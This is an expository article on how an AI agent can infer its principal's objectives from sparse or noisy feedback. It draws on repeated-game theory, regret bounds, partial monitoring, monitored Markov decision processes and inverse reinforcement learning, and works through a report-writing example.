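# How an AI agent learns its principal's objectives from sparse feedback in repeated interaction

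## The problem: acting repeatedly for someone whose payoffs are unknown

People often delegate tasks without stating all their preferences, as when an editor hires an assistant or a company has an AI system produce its weekly reports. Economists call the party whose interests count the principal and the party who acts for it the agent. The agent starts without knowing exactly what the principal wants. An agent that acts only once can do little better than guess, but one that acts many times for the same principal can learn from comments, corrections, or what the principal does next. It has to keep working while it learns, and each wrong guess leaves the principal somewhat worse off.

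The problem is hardest when feedback is sparse, meaning that information about the principal's payoffs arrives in few rounds, with errors, or only through the principal's own behaviour. Relevant theory comes from computer science, which has studied how a machine can infer a person's goals and what a learning algorithm can guarantee. It also comes from game theory, which has studied what patient players can achieve in a long relationship, usually assuming that they all know the payoffs.

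### The order of play

Chance, which game theorists call "nature", first draws the principal's type θ, a parameter that determines how much each of the agent's actions is worth to the principal. The principal knows θ, but the agent knows only the prior probability of each type. In each round, the agent chooses an action a and the principal receives the payoff u(a, θ). The agent may then receive a signal about θ, in which case it revises its belief about the type. The type stays the same from round to round.

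Suppose an assistant writes one report per round and can make it brief or full. The principal wants the same kind in every round, and at the start each kind is equally likely to be the wanted one. A report of the wanted kind gives a payoff of 1, and a report of the other kind gives 0. A comment arrives in 10% of rounds, naming the wanted kind 80% of the time and the other kind 20% of the time. Errors are independent across comments, and neither the timing nor the content of a comment depends on which kind of report the assistant has just written. Before any comment arrives, the assistant's expected payoff is 0.5 per round, compared with 1 if it knew which kind the principal wanted.

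The problem arises only if the assistant cannot see the payoff. If it saw a single 0 for a brief report, it would know that the principal wanted a full one and would have nothing left to learn after one round. Much of game theory assumes that players do see their payoffs. In *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, a set of MIT lectures, Wolitzky (2024) remarks that in most applications it is natural to let players observe their own payoffs, which then ought to count as an extra signal. An assistant with sparse feedback lacks that signal.

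Published models differ in the order of play. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the principal acts too. Each round, a human and a robot both see the state of the world, choose their actions and then observe each other's choice, while θ stays fixed. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the human moves first and the assistant responds to what it saw the human do. Here θ can change from round to round, provided that nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The assistant does see its reward, but that settles much less than it would in the report-writing example, because θ may be different in the next round.

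### Shared payoffs and conflicting payoffs

In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot receives the same payoff as the human, and its only disadvantage is that it does not know what the human values. In one example, a robot makes office supplies for a human who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The robot can make 90 of one item or 50 of both. If it expects θ to be 0.8, it should make 90 paperclips. If it expects θ to be between 4/9 and 5/9, it should make the mixed batch, which is worth 50, more than the expected value of 90 of either item, so uncertainty about θ can lead the robot to hedge.

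Shared payoffs also give the human a reason to teach, since what the robot learns increases the reward for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies needs to track only the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. The proof assumes that the two can coordinate perfectly before the human observes θ. Real pairs often cannot, and they may settle on a poor convention even when their interests are identical.

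*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example of an agent who can make no effort, a moderate effort or a large effort, at costs of 0, 1 and 2. These choices bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average. The principal sees only the outcome, which depends partly on luck, and not the effort. The agent knows what the principal values but will still do nothing unless the principal pays. A contract that pays 1 for the middling outcome and 3 for the best one induces moderate effort and leaves the principal with 2. The optimal contract pays 3 for the best outcome and nothing otherwise. The agent is then indifferent between moderate and large effort and is assumed to break the tie in the principal's favour, so the principal keeps 3.5.

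So learning θ solves the whole problem, apart from coordination, when payoffs are shared, but may solve none of it when they conflict. The two cases also need different proofs, so a theorem proved for one can't be assumed to hold for the other. Proofs for shared payoffs can rely on the fact that any improvement for one side is an improvement for the other, and that each side can trust the other's signals. When payoffs conflict, a signal may be an attempt at manipulation, and good behaviour depends on rewards or threats.

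Which case fits an AI agent is debatable. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that the agents economists study have desires of their own, whereas AI misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because anyone who could characterise the correct reward function could program it in. Ten years later, Dütting and colleagues applied contract theory to AI agents as well, and suggested aligning a marketing agent's incentives by paying it for results instead of by the token. The two positions may conflict less than they seem to, since the agent's provider presumably collects the money. But the 2016 argument assumes that an agent given a reward function will pursue it, and that assumption can be disputed. Which case applies depends on the payoffs the agent acts on, and we can't infer those just from its being a machine.

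Much of the literature on learning in principal–agent problems studies the reverse case, in which the principal learns the agent's payoffs. For example, *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) presents an algorithm for a principal whose agent has private types and private rewards.

### Patience, monitoring and the folk theorem

When the players' payoffs conflict, the prospect of future rounds can partly substitute for a contract. An agent may forgo a gain now if taking it would reduce its payoffs in later rounds. The strength of this incentive depends on how much the players value future payoffs and on what they can observe.

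The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. A stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃, … is worth (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …), where the factor 1 − δ keeps the total on the same scale as a single round's payoff. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. The report-writing assistant can expect one comment over the ten-round horizon when δ = 0.9, and about ten comments over the hundred-round horizon when δ = 0.99.

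Monitoring is what the players see of each other's actions. Under perfect monitoring, they see the actions themselves. Under imperfect public monitoring, they all see the same noisy signal. In Wolitzky's example, firms choose output and then observe one market price, which also depends on random demand. Under private monitoring, each player sees its own signal, as when each firm sees only its own sales. Monitoring is separate from feedback about payoffs. The principal who reads every report monitors the assistant perfectly, but the assistant learns hardly anything about what its reports are worth to the principal.

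*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that patience and the precision of monitoring together limit how strong players' incentives can be. People seem to adapt to poor monitoring. In the laboratory experiment of *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, subjects kept cooperating under all three kinds of monitoring, though they used different strategies in each.

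The standard result on patient players is easiest to see in a prisoner's dilemma. Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, also MIT lectures, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

One might read cooperation as careful work on the agent's side and fair payment on the principal's. Played once, the game has a single equilibrium, in which both defect and get 0, because defecting pays more whatever the other does. That outcome is inefficient. An outcome is efficient if no player can gain from it without another losing, and here both would gain by moving to mutual cooperation. (With a shared payoff the efficient outcome is simply the one with the highest common payoff.)

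Suppose the game repeats forever under perfect monitoring, and both players follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 1. A player who defects gets 2 once and 0 from then on, which is worth 2(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/2.

The folk theorem generalises this. A pair of payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it on average by mixing the outcomes in the table. It is individually rational if each player gets at least its minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. In the table above, the minmax payoff is 0 for both players, because the worst either can do to the other is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete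 Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the classical result that, for any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minmax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has an equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs, provided the players discount the future little enough. The proof uses grim trigger again, with the minmax punishment in place of mutual defection.

The theorem covers many outcomes. Suppose the players follow a public lottery each round. With probability 0.4 the row player cooperates while the column player defects, and otherwise both cooperate. The row player then averages 0.2 and the column player 1.4. If any deviation triggers permanent defection, this arrangement is an equilibrium once δ reaches 5/6. Ozdaglar gives another game in which repetition supports payoffs of 1 each in every round, although the only one-shot equilibrium gives both players 2.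 Patience therefore makes both good and bad outcomes possible, and the theorem does not determine which will occur.

It also matters whether the threats are believable. In an example from Ozdaglar, one player can punish the other only by losing 100 in every round of the punishment, and it is hard to see why anyone would carry out that threat. Fudenberg and Maskin solve this problem for two players by making the punishment temporary. After a deviation, both players minmax each other for a set number of rounds and then return to the original plan. For three or more players, they add a condition on the set of feasible payoffs so that the players can reward whoever carried out a punishment. No such solution works in the prisoner's dilemma when everyone knows which round is the last. Both players defect in that round whatever has happened, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before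 it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

For an agent that does not know its principal's payoffs, the more serious problem is the assumption that each player knows the whole payoff table and sees every move. Without knowing θ, the agent cannot work out which payoffs are feasible, what the principal's minmax level is, or whether a given response would punish the principal.

### Regret and the two meanings of "learning rate"

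Equilibrium theory describes where players could settle but explains little about how a learner gets there. To study the learning process, computer scientists use regret, the payoff lost over T rounds compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. In the report-writing example, the best fixed policy is to write the wanted kind of report every time, for a total payoff of T, so the assistant's regret is the number of reports of the wrong kind. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round goes to zero as T grows.

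Such guarantees depend on what feedback the learner receives. With full-information feedback, it learns after each round what reward every available action would have earned. With bandit feedback, it learns only the reward of the action it took. The report-writing assistant has even less to learn from, because it receives no feedback in nine rounds out of ten.

Regret also depends on the benchmark. Suppose the kind of report the principal wants changes at random every round, and the principal can type one of two words before the assistant writes. If the principal always types the same word, no fixed rule for the assistant earns much more than half a point per round, so an assistant that earns half a point has almost no regret relative to the best fixed rule. But if the two players used the words as a code for the wanted report, they would earn 1 point every round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues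 therefore measure assistance regret, which compares the players' joint earnings with those of the best pair of policies, one for the principal and one for the assistant. By this measure, the players lose half a point per round when the principal always types the same word.

"Learning rate" can mean either step size or convergence rate here. Step size, the usual meaning in machine learning, determines how far a learner moves its estimate after one observation, and the designer chooses it. A common update adds to the old estimate a fraction η of the gap between the observation and that estimate. If the estimate is 0.5 and the observation is 1, a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 0.55 and a step size of 0.5 moves it to 0.75. Convergence rate is how fast error or regret shrinks as rounds accumulate, and it is derived by analyzing the learner. A larger step size does not imply faster convergence.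 If a fifth of the comments are wrong, a learner that always takes large steps will keep moving its estimate sharply toward the wrong ones.

No-regret guarantees can take very different numbers of rounds to become useful. Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, study a principal learning which contract to offer. They find that the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds grows as T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of distinct outcomes on which payment can depend. That is T^(2/3) for two outcomes and T^(3/4) for three. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret that grows as the square root of T brings the average loss per round down to 0.1 after 100 rounds, while T^(2/3) needs 1,000 rounds and T^(3/4) needs 10,000. All three rates count as no-regret, but regret weights every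 round equally. A principal with a discount factor of δ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 rounds, so a guarantee that takes 10,000 rounds to show would be worth very little to that principal.

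## What sparse feedback can reveal about payoffs

### How many comments the assistant needs

The report-writing assistant can expect about ten comments over 100 rounds, and we can use Bayes' rule to check whether that is enough. The assistant starts with even odds between "brief" and "full". Comments are right four times as often as they are wrong, so each one naming "brief" multiplies the odds on brief by 4, and each one naming "full" divides them by 4. Each comment therefore shifts the log odds by ln 4 (about 1.39), and the assistant only has to track how many more comments name one kind than the other.

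A belief of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. A lead of two comments gives odds of only 16 to 1, or 94.1%, so the assistant has to wait for a lead of three, which gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

Each comment moves the lead toward the truth with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The lead reaches three on the correct side with probability 64/65 and on the wrong side with probability 1/65. The final lead, counted as positive when it favours the truth, averages 3 × 64/65 − 3 × 1/65, or about 2.91. Each comment adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to the lead on average, so the assistant needs about 2.91/0.6 ≈ 4.85 comments on average. At one comment every ten rounds, that takes about 48 rounds, nearly half the principal's horizon.

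Meanwhile, the assistant can write whichever kind of report is ahead in the count. It should keep counting after it reaches 95%. If it stopped at a lead of three, it would have a 1/65 chance of writing the wrong kind forever, so its expected regret would grow without limit. If it keeps counting, the two kinds are level for an average of 1.67 periods between changes in the count, and the wrong kind is ahead for an average of 0.56. Each period lasts ten rounds on average, and the assistant guesses when the count is level, so it writes an average of about 14 unwanted reports in total, however long the relationship lasts.

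The calculation requires the assistant to know how reliable the comments are. If it wrongly believed that they were right 95% of the time, it would reach 95% confidence after one comment but be wrong in one case out of five. It would need a different calculation if silence carried information. Suppose the principal complained after one in five unwanted reports and never after a wanted one. One complaint would then prove that reports of that kind were unwanted, and each report that drew no complaint would multiply the odds that its kind was wanted by 1.25. Fourteen reports of the same kind without a complaint would raise the assistant's confidence above 95%.

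### Payoffs that feedback cannot tell apart

The assistant in this example already knows that a wanted report is worth 1 and an unwanted one 0. It could not learn these values from the comments, because a principal who gained 100 from each wanted report could send the same comments. A payoff function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which payoff functions would generate the same data under various kinds of feedback. By the paper's criterion, feedback is sufficient for a decision if every payoff function that fits the data leads to the same decision.

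| Feedback, in unlimited supply | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total payoff of each whole job | The value of every job | How the total divides among the steps |
| Exact long-run value of each action | The average payoff of each action in each situation | How that average divides among the action's possible results |
| Comparisons with errors that become rarer as the gap widens | The size of the differences | For whole jobs, the division among steps and a constant; for single steps too, almost nothing |
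| Comparisons without errors | The ranking | The size of the differences |
| Corrections that show the best behaviour | The best actions in that environment | How much worse the other actions are |

Suppose every job consists of an outline and a report. Adding 0.5 to the payoff of the outline and subtracting 0.5 from that of the report leaves the total unchanged, so scores for whole jobs can't distinguish the new payoff function from the original. Both functions also lead to the same behaviour. The general version of this change, called potential shaping, adds δΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the payoff of each move from a situation s to a situation s′, where δ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the situation. Over a whole job, the additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting situation, which the agent can't change.

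Approval can reflect an action's immediate reward or its long-run value. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) contrasts its approach with the TAMER framework, in which a human teacher's signals express long-run value. An editor who approves an outline, for example, may be thinking of the report that will come of it. Exact long-run values would reveal a great deal about payoffs, as the table shows, but a thumbs-up is much coarser.

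When a judge compares two options, the judge's errors can reveal how much the options differ in value. A common model of a fallible judge makes the probability of preferring A to B equal to exp(βG(A)) / (exp(βG(A)) + exp(βG(B))), where G is the total payoff and β measures how reliably the judge picks the better option. With β = 1, the judge prefers an option worth 1 to an option worth 0 about 73% of the time, and an option worth 3 to an option worth 0 about 95% of the time. The agent can therefore infer the size of the difference from the frequency of errors. A judge who never errs picks the better option every time in both cases and reveals only the ranking. But this inference depends on the model of error. The principal in the report-writing example errs in 20% of comments however much the payoffs differ, so those errors reveal nothing about the scale. And if the agent doesn't know β, it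 can't tell a reliable judge of small differences from an unreliable judge of large ones.

Corrections usually leave the scale of the payoffs open too. Skalse and colleagues find that the ambiguity in most kinds of feedback is harmless if the agent only needs to choose the best behaviour in an unchanged environment. Comparisons without errors are an exception, because they reveal only a ranking, which isn't enough when results are uncertain. Suppose the assistant can write a plain report, or attempt an ambitious one that succeeds half the time. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, so the attempt is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant should write the plain report if that is worth 0.6, but attempt the ambitious one if the plain report is worth only 0.4, even though the principal ranks the three results in the same order in both cases.

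Ambiguity about payoffs that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose each report goes to one of two readers with equal probability, and the assistant has learned that a report is worth 0.5 on average. The report may be worth 1 to the first reader and nothing to the second, or 0.5 to both. If the first reader later receives nine reports in ten, the average rises to 0.9 in the first case and stays at 0.5 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when payoffs can depend on an action's result, as here, feedback from the old environment may place no constraint on the average payoffs of actions whose results now have different probabilities.

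These results assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the principal produces it. An agent with sparse feedback has little data and cannot be sure its model is correct. The principal may distort the feedback on purpose, or may still be learning what it wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case.

### When only a costly action is informative

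In the cases so far, the agent received the same feedback whatever it did. Often, though, it has to choose between doing useful work and finding out what would be useful. Partial monitoring is the general theory of that choice. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) sets out the finite version, in which two tables describe the game. One gives the agent's loss for each action and outcome, and the other gives the signal the agent sees, which need not reveal the loss.

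Suppose the comments stop and the kind of report the principal wants now varies at random. The principal wants a brief one in a fixed but unknown share of rounds. In each round, the assistant can write either kind of report, or it can ask which kind the principal needs and deliver nothing.

| Action | Loss if the principal wants brief | Loss if the principal wants full | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
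| Write a brief report | 0 | 1 | None |
| Write a full report | 1 | 0 | None |
| Ask | 1 | 1 | The wanted kind |

Asking never does better than writing, but it is the only way the assistant learns. If it asks in m rounds, it loses on the order of m. Its estimate of how often the principal wants each kind is then off by about 1/√m, and acting on that estimate can lose about 1/√m in each later round, or T/√m over T rounds. The sum m + T/√m is smallest when m is of order T^(2/3), and the regret then grows at the same rate. The assistant should therefore ask on the order of 100 times over 1,000 rounds, and on the order of 10,000 times over a million rounds.

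Games with this rate form the class called hard. Changing the example produces the other three classes:

- If the assistant saw the payoff of each report it wrote, it could learn while doing useful work. The game would be easy, with regret of order √T.
- If it could not ask, writing brief and writing full would give the same empty signal. The game would be hopeless, with regret of order T in the worst case.
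- If a full report always served the principal at least as well as a brief one, the assistant could write full reports from the start. The game would be trivial, with regret of zero.

*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) distinguishes easy games, where the learner can get the information it needs from actions that are only slightly worse than the best one, from hard games, where it has to take a much worse action. The condition that separates them is called local observability. Roughly, it holds if the learner can compare two near-best actions without taking a clearly worse one.

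Every finite game belongs to one of the four classes, which was proved in stages. Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that regret is either of order T or at most of order T^(3/4), and later work lowered the second bound to T^(2/3) (*An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring*, 2012). *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) established the four rates for nearly all games with two outcomes. Bartók, Foster, Pál, Rakhlin and Szepesvári gave a nearly complete classification in 2014, leaving out some games with duplicate or otherwise degenerate actions. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification.

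The rates describe the worst case, which includes principals who are almost indifferent between two actions. A particular principal may be much easier to learn about. In the original report-writing example, the two types are far apart and the type never changes, so the expected regret stays near 14 instead of growing with √T. The classification also doesn't distinguish between methods for hopeless games, although some lose less per round than others. Lattimore and Szepesvári list a finer measure of regret for those games as an open problem.

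### Rewards that cost money or stay hidden

Krueger and colleagues study a hard problem in which an agent chooses among several actions with unknown average rewards and sees the reward in a given round only if it pays a fixed cost c.

An agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by Δ. In an ordinary bandit problem, it loses only Δ each time it tries the worse action, so its total loss is about 1/Δ. With a fee of c per observation, it loses at least c each time, even if the two actions are nearly equal, so its total loss is about c/Δ². When Δ is 0.1, the total loss is about 10 in the ordinary problem and about 100c with the fee.

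Krueger and colleagues show that the agent should pay for all its observations at the start. If an observation isn't worth the fee in this round, it won't be worth it in the next, because the agent will have learned nothing more and will have fewer rounds left to use the information. The difficult decision is when to stop. The natural rule of paying only if the next observation is worth more than its fee makes the agent stop too early.

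The report-writing example shows why. Suppose again that the principal's type is fixed and that the assistant can buy comments with the same 80% reliability. One comment raises its chance of writing the wanted kind from 50% to 80%. A second comment alone adds nothing, because the assistant has no reason to change course whether it agrees with the first or disagrees and brings the odds back to even. But two more comments can together overturn the first, and following the majority of all three raises the chance to 89.6%. Over 100 rounds, that is worth 9.6 points more than stopping after one comment. An assistant that values comments one at a time would never buy the second, even at a tiny fee.

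Krueger and colleagues propose a heuristic that looks further ahead. It estimates how many observations in a row the agent would need to change its mind about the best action, multiplies that number by the fee, and compares the result with the loss the agent expects if it commits now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, with fees of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the alternatives, but it handled different fees better. Krueger and colleagues also point out that in tasks with several steps, some rewards are never worth paying to observe. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a reward for reaching that position can't affect any choice.

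An agent that can pay a fee for feedback is guaranteed an answer, but in other settings the supervisor may be absent or a sensor may cover only part of a building. The monitored Markov decision process models these settings. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states. Each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The reward counts toward the objective either way. The agent can sometimes influence the monitor, for instance by switching on a sensor.

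Sparse feedback, where the agent doesn't see some of its rewards, differs from what computer scientists usually call sparse reward, where the agent sees every reward but most are zero. Sparse feedback also defeats a common exploration strategy, in which the agent assumes that untested options are excellent and tries them. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi et al., 2024) gives an example in which an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large coin further away, and sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so it learns nothing and does the same again. To discover that the large coin is worth more, it must first press the button, which earns no reward.

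Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that those rewards have the lowest possible value and looks for the best policy under that assumption. In some episodes, its algorithm pursues rewards and assumes the lowest possible value for any it has never seen. In others, it tries to observe those unseen rewards, gradually giving up on each one as failed attempts accumulate. Without those attempts, this assumption would keep the agent away from rewards that it could have observed with more effort.

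With high probability, the algorithm performs within a chosen margin of the best cautious policy in all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that no algorithm can essentially improve on this dependence on 1/ρ. In the report-writing example, halving the frequency of comments from 10% to 5% likewise doubles the average wait for a lead of three, to about 97 rounds.

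The test used a small grid containing a treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10 and some squares whose reward of −10 was never visible to the agent. Other rewards were visible 5% of the time, and only while a monitor was on, which subtracted 0.2 from the agent's reward per step. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure and avoid the hidden squares, while the earlier method of Parisi and colleagues kept visiting them. Knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the learning time by 30%. However, the test favors a pessimistic algorithm because the hidden squares really did have the worst possible reward. If one of them had held a larger treasure, the same policy would never have reached it.

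An agent can also estimate hidden rewards from similar cases in which it saw the reward. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, use a robot that waters house plants, earning 1 for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. They trained a neural network to predict rewards from the cases in which the robot could see them. In some environments this produced nearly optimal behaviour, even though the observed rewards alone did not determine the best policy. In others the network extended the pattern to cases where it did not hold, and the robot behaved badly. To address this, they train several reward models and choose a policy that does well under the most pessimistic one. The designer still has to judge whether the similarity holds where rewards are always hidden, because the data cannot be used to test it there.

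### Corrections over many tasks

Corrections across different tasks can reveal the principal's payoffs, which corrections in a single task may never do. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same human in a series of tasks. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's payoffs from their behaviour.) The total reward in each task is θ + R. The agent knows R, the reward specific to the task, such as a reward for parking a car. It does not know θ, which stays the same across tasks and covers general concerns such as not blocking the neighbours' cars.

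In each round, the agent receives a task and proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the human counts a mistake and shows the agent the optimal behaviour. Otherwise the human shows nothing. The agent tries to make as few mistakes as possible.

The agent can measure θ by comparing it with the known reward R. Suppose the human can stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth zero. If the human stays, θ + R is at least zero there, so θ is at least −R. An agent that chooses the tasks can set R so that each demonstration halves the range of possible values of θ in every state at once. If each component of θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations reduce the error to below 0.01, however many states there are. The number of demonstrations grows as log(1/ε), where ε is now the permitted error in θ. Only a constant added to every state's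 payoff remains unknown, and it never affects a decision.

An agent usually has to take the tasks it is given. If every task is the same, it can copy the first correction and make no further mistakes, though it may never learn θ. Amin and colleagues give an algorithm for tasks in any order, even one designed to cause mistakes. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (the many-dimensional version of an ellipse) of possible values for θ and acts as if the centre were the true value. After a correction, it discards the half of the ellipsoid in which the agent's choice would have been at least as good as the human's, then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around what remains.

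Each correction shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown components of θ. The algorithm never discards values very close to the true θ, so the shrinking has to stop, and the agent makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes. With ten components and a tolerance ε of 0.1, the limit is about 1,065, however many tasks the agent faces. Amin and colleagues also prove that every algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case, so there may be room to improve the dependence on d.

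A limit on mistakes is weaker than a no-regret guarantee, because it ignores losses smaller than ε. An agent that lost just under 0.1 in each of 10,000 tasks would lose almost 1,000 in total without making a counted mistake. The limit also assumes that the human notices every mistake and always demonstrates the best behaviour. If the human noticed only one mistake in ten, at random, the expected number of mistakes could be up to ten times as high, because the agent learns nothing from the mistakes the human misses. Wrong corrections are more damaging, because they can make the ellipsoid algorithm discard the true θ with no guarantee of recovering it. In the report-writing example, by contrast, later comments can outweigh a wrong one.

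## Observing a principal who is still learning

Amin and colleagues' agent can trust every correction because the human already knows the best behaviour. Many principals are still learning what works best. An editor who has never commissioned a weekly report may need to read a few of each kind of report to find out which is more useful, and will be guessing at first. An agent that sees only such a principal's choices has to learn from them even though some may be mistakes.

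### When the agent acts on suggestions

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards. In each round, the principal suggests an option, the agent carries out that option or a different one, and the principal sees the reward. The agent sees only the suggestions and its own choices.

If the principal already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes, the agent could choose whatever the principal had suggested most often. Its expected total loss would then stay below a fixed limit, however long the interaction lasted.

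The same rule can fail when the principal is still learning. Suppose the principal knows that a brief report is worth 0.5. A full report is worth 1 in 80% of cases and nothing otherwise, but the principal has to discover that. If the first full report is worth nothing, a principal who goes by past averages will start suggesting brief ones. Once "brief" is the most frequent suggestion, the agent writes only brief reports, so the principal never sees another full one and the pair loses an average of 0.3 points per round.

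The agent can prevent this by occasionally trying every option, less and less often but never stopping. The principal's averages then approach the true ones. Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss goes to zero if the principal suggests the option with the best current average more often than any other.

Some principals who learn badly alone are easy to help. For example, a principal who repeats an option after a reward of 1 and switches at random after a 0 will keep abandoning good options. But each of the principal's suggestions reveals the last reward, so the agent can run a standard bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this principal and agent together lost an average of 3.5 points relative to always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Across a dozen simulated principals, those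 whose early suggestions revealed more about the best option tended to do better with help (the correlation between information and loss was −0.82).

The agent's help raised the principal's total reward by 3.75 points, but only when the agent knew how the principal learned. When the agent assumed that the principal already knew the best option, its help lowered the total by about 2 points. The simulated principals used simple strategies, and Chan and colleagues note that real people may learn in other ways.

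### Two models of a learning principal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an agent can learn about a principal without assuming that the principal follows one particular strategy. Their agent watches the principal act and learn from its own rewards, and revises its estimate of the payoffs after each round. Because it only watches, the agent can't trap the principal in a bad habit or prompt it to try anything new.

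One of the two models of the principal is a no-regret principal, which may choose its actions by any method as long as its regret over T rounds is at most f(T), where f(T) grows more slowly than T.

A Boltzmann-rational principal estimates each action's payoff and picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated payoff), like the fallible judge described earlier. The estimates improve over time. The sum of the largest errors in each round is at most f(T) over T rounds, where f(T) again grows more slowly than T.

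Few patterns of behavior fit both models. With β = 1 and two actions worth 1 and 0, a Boltzmann principal that estimates both values perfectly still picks the worse action 27% of the time, so its average loss never goes to zero.

How well the agent can do also depends on how we measure its error. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use several measures, each added up over all rounds:

| Error measure | What counts as error in a round | No-regret principal | Boltzmann principal |
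|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | The payoff lost by taking the action that looks best to the agent | At most 1 + f(T) | Conjecture |
| KL divergence | How far a Boltzmann chooser's behaviour under the estimated payoffs differs from its behaviour under the true ones | Grows in proportion to T in the worst case | Conjecture |
| Largest payoff error | The biggest error in the estimated payoff of any action | Grows in proportion to T in the worst case | Bound proved, once the principal has tried every action |

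(KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.)

### Why copying the last action works

For a no-regret principal, the agent can keep its best-response error low by copying. In round 1 it picks any action. After that, it assigns a payoff of 1 to whatever the principal did in the previous round and 0 to everything else, so the action that looks best is always the principal's last one. The proof takes four steps:

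1. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's arbitrary first action loses at most 1.
2. In every later round, the agent loses exactly what the principal lost one round before.
3. Over rounds 2 to T, the agent's losses therefore add up to the principal's losses over rounds 1 to T − 1, which are at most f(T).
4. The total is at most 1 + f(T).

Suppose the principal needs brief reports but tries full ones in rounds 1, 3 and 7. The agent copies those mistakes in rounds 2, 4 and 8. It loses 3 points, or 4 if its first guess was also wrong.

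The argument also works when observations are sparse. Suppose the agent sees the principal's action in only 10% of rounds, at random, and copies the last action it saw. The agent may miss some of the principal's mistakes, but it copies each one it sees for ten rounds on average. These two effects cancel, so each of the principal's mistakes causes at most one mistake by the agent on average. The agent also has to wait about ten rounds for its first observation, so its expected error is at most 10 + f(T).

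Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the result to tasks in which actions lead from one situation to another. The agent copies the principal's last action in the same situation, and the 1 in the bound becomes the number of situations. They only sketch the proof, which also seems to require that no single wrong action does lasting damage. If an uninformed first move could not be undone, the agent might lose far more than 1 from that move.

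### Why a no-regret principal doesn't reveal the rest

An agent that copies its principal can find a good action without learning the payoffs. Suppose the principal writes a brief report in every round. Brief reports might be worth 1 and full ones 0, or both might be worth 0.5. The principal has zero regret and behaves identically in both cases, so the agent must make the same estimate in both. Because the two possible values of a brief report differ by 0.5, the agent's errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.5 per round. Over T rounds, the total error is therefore at least T/4 in one of the cases, whatever method the agent uses.

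The same example rules out a useful bound on KL divergence. With β = 1, a Boltzmann chooser would write brief reports 73% of the time if the payoffs were 1 and 0, but 50% of the time if the payoffs were equal. The agent can't tell which behaviour to predict.

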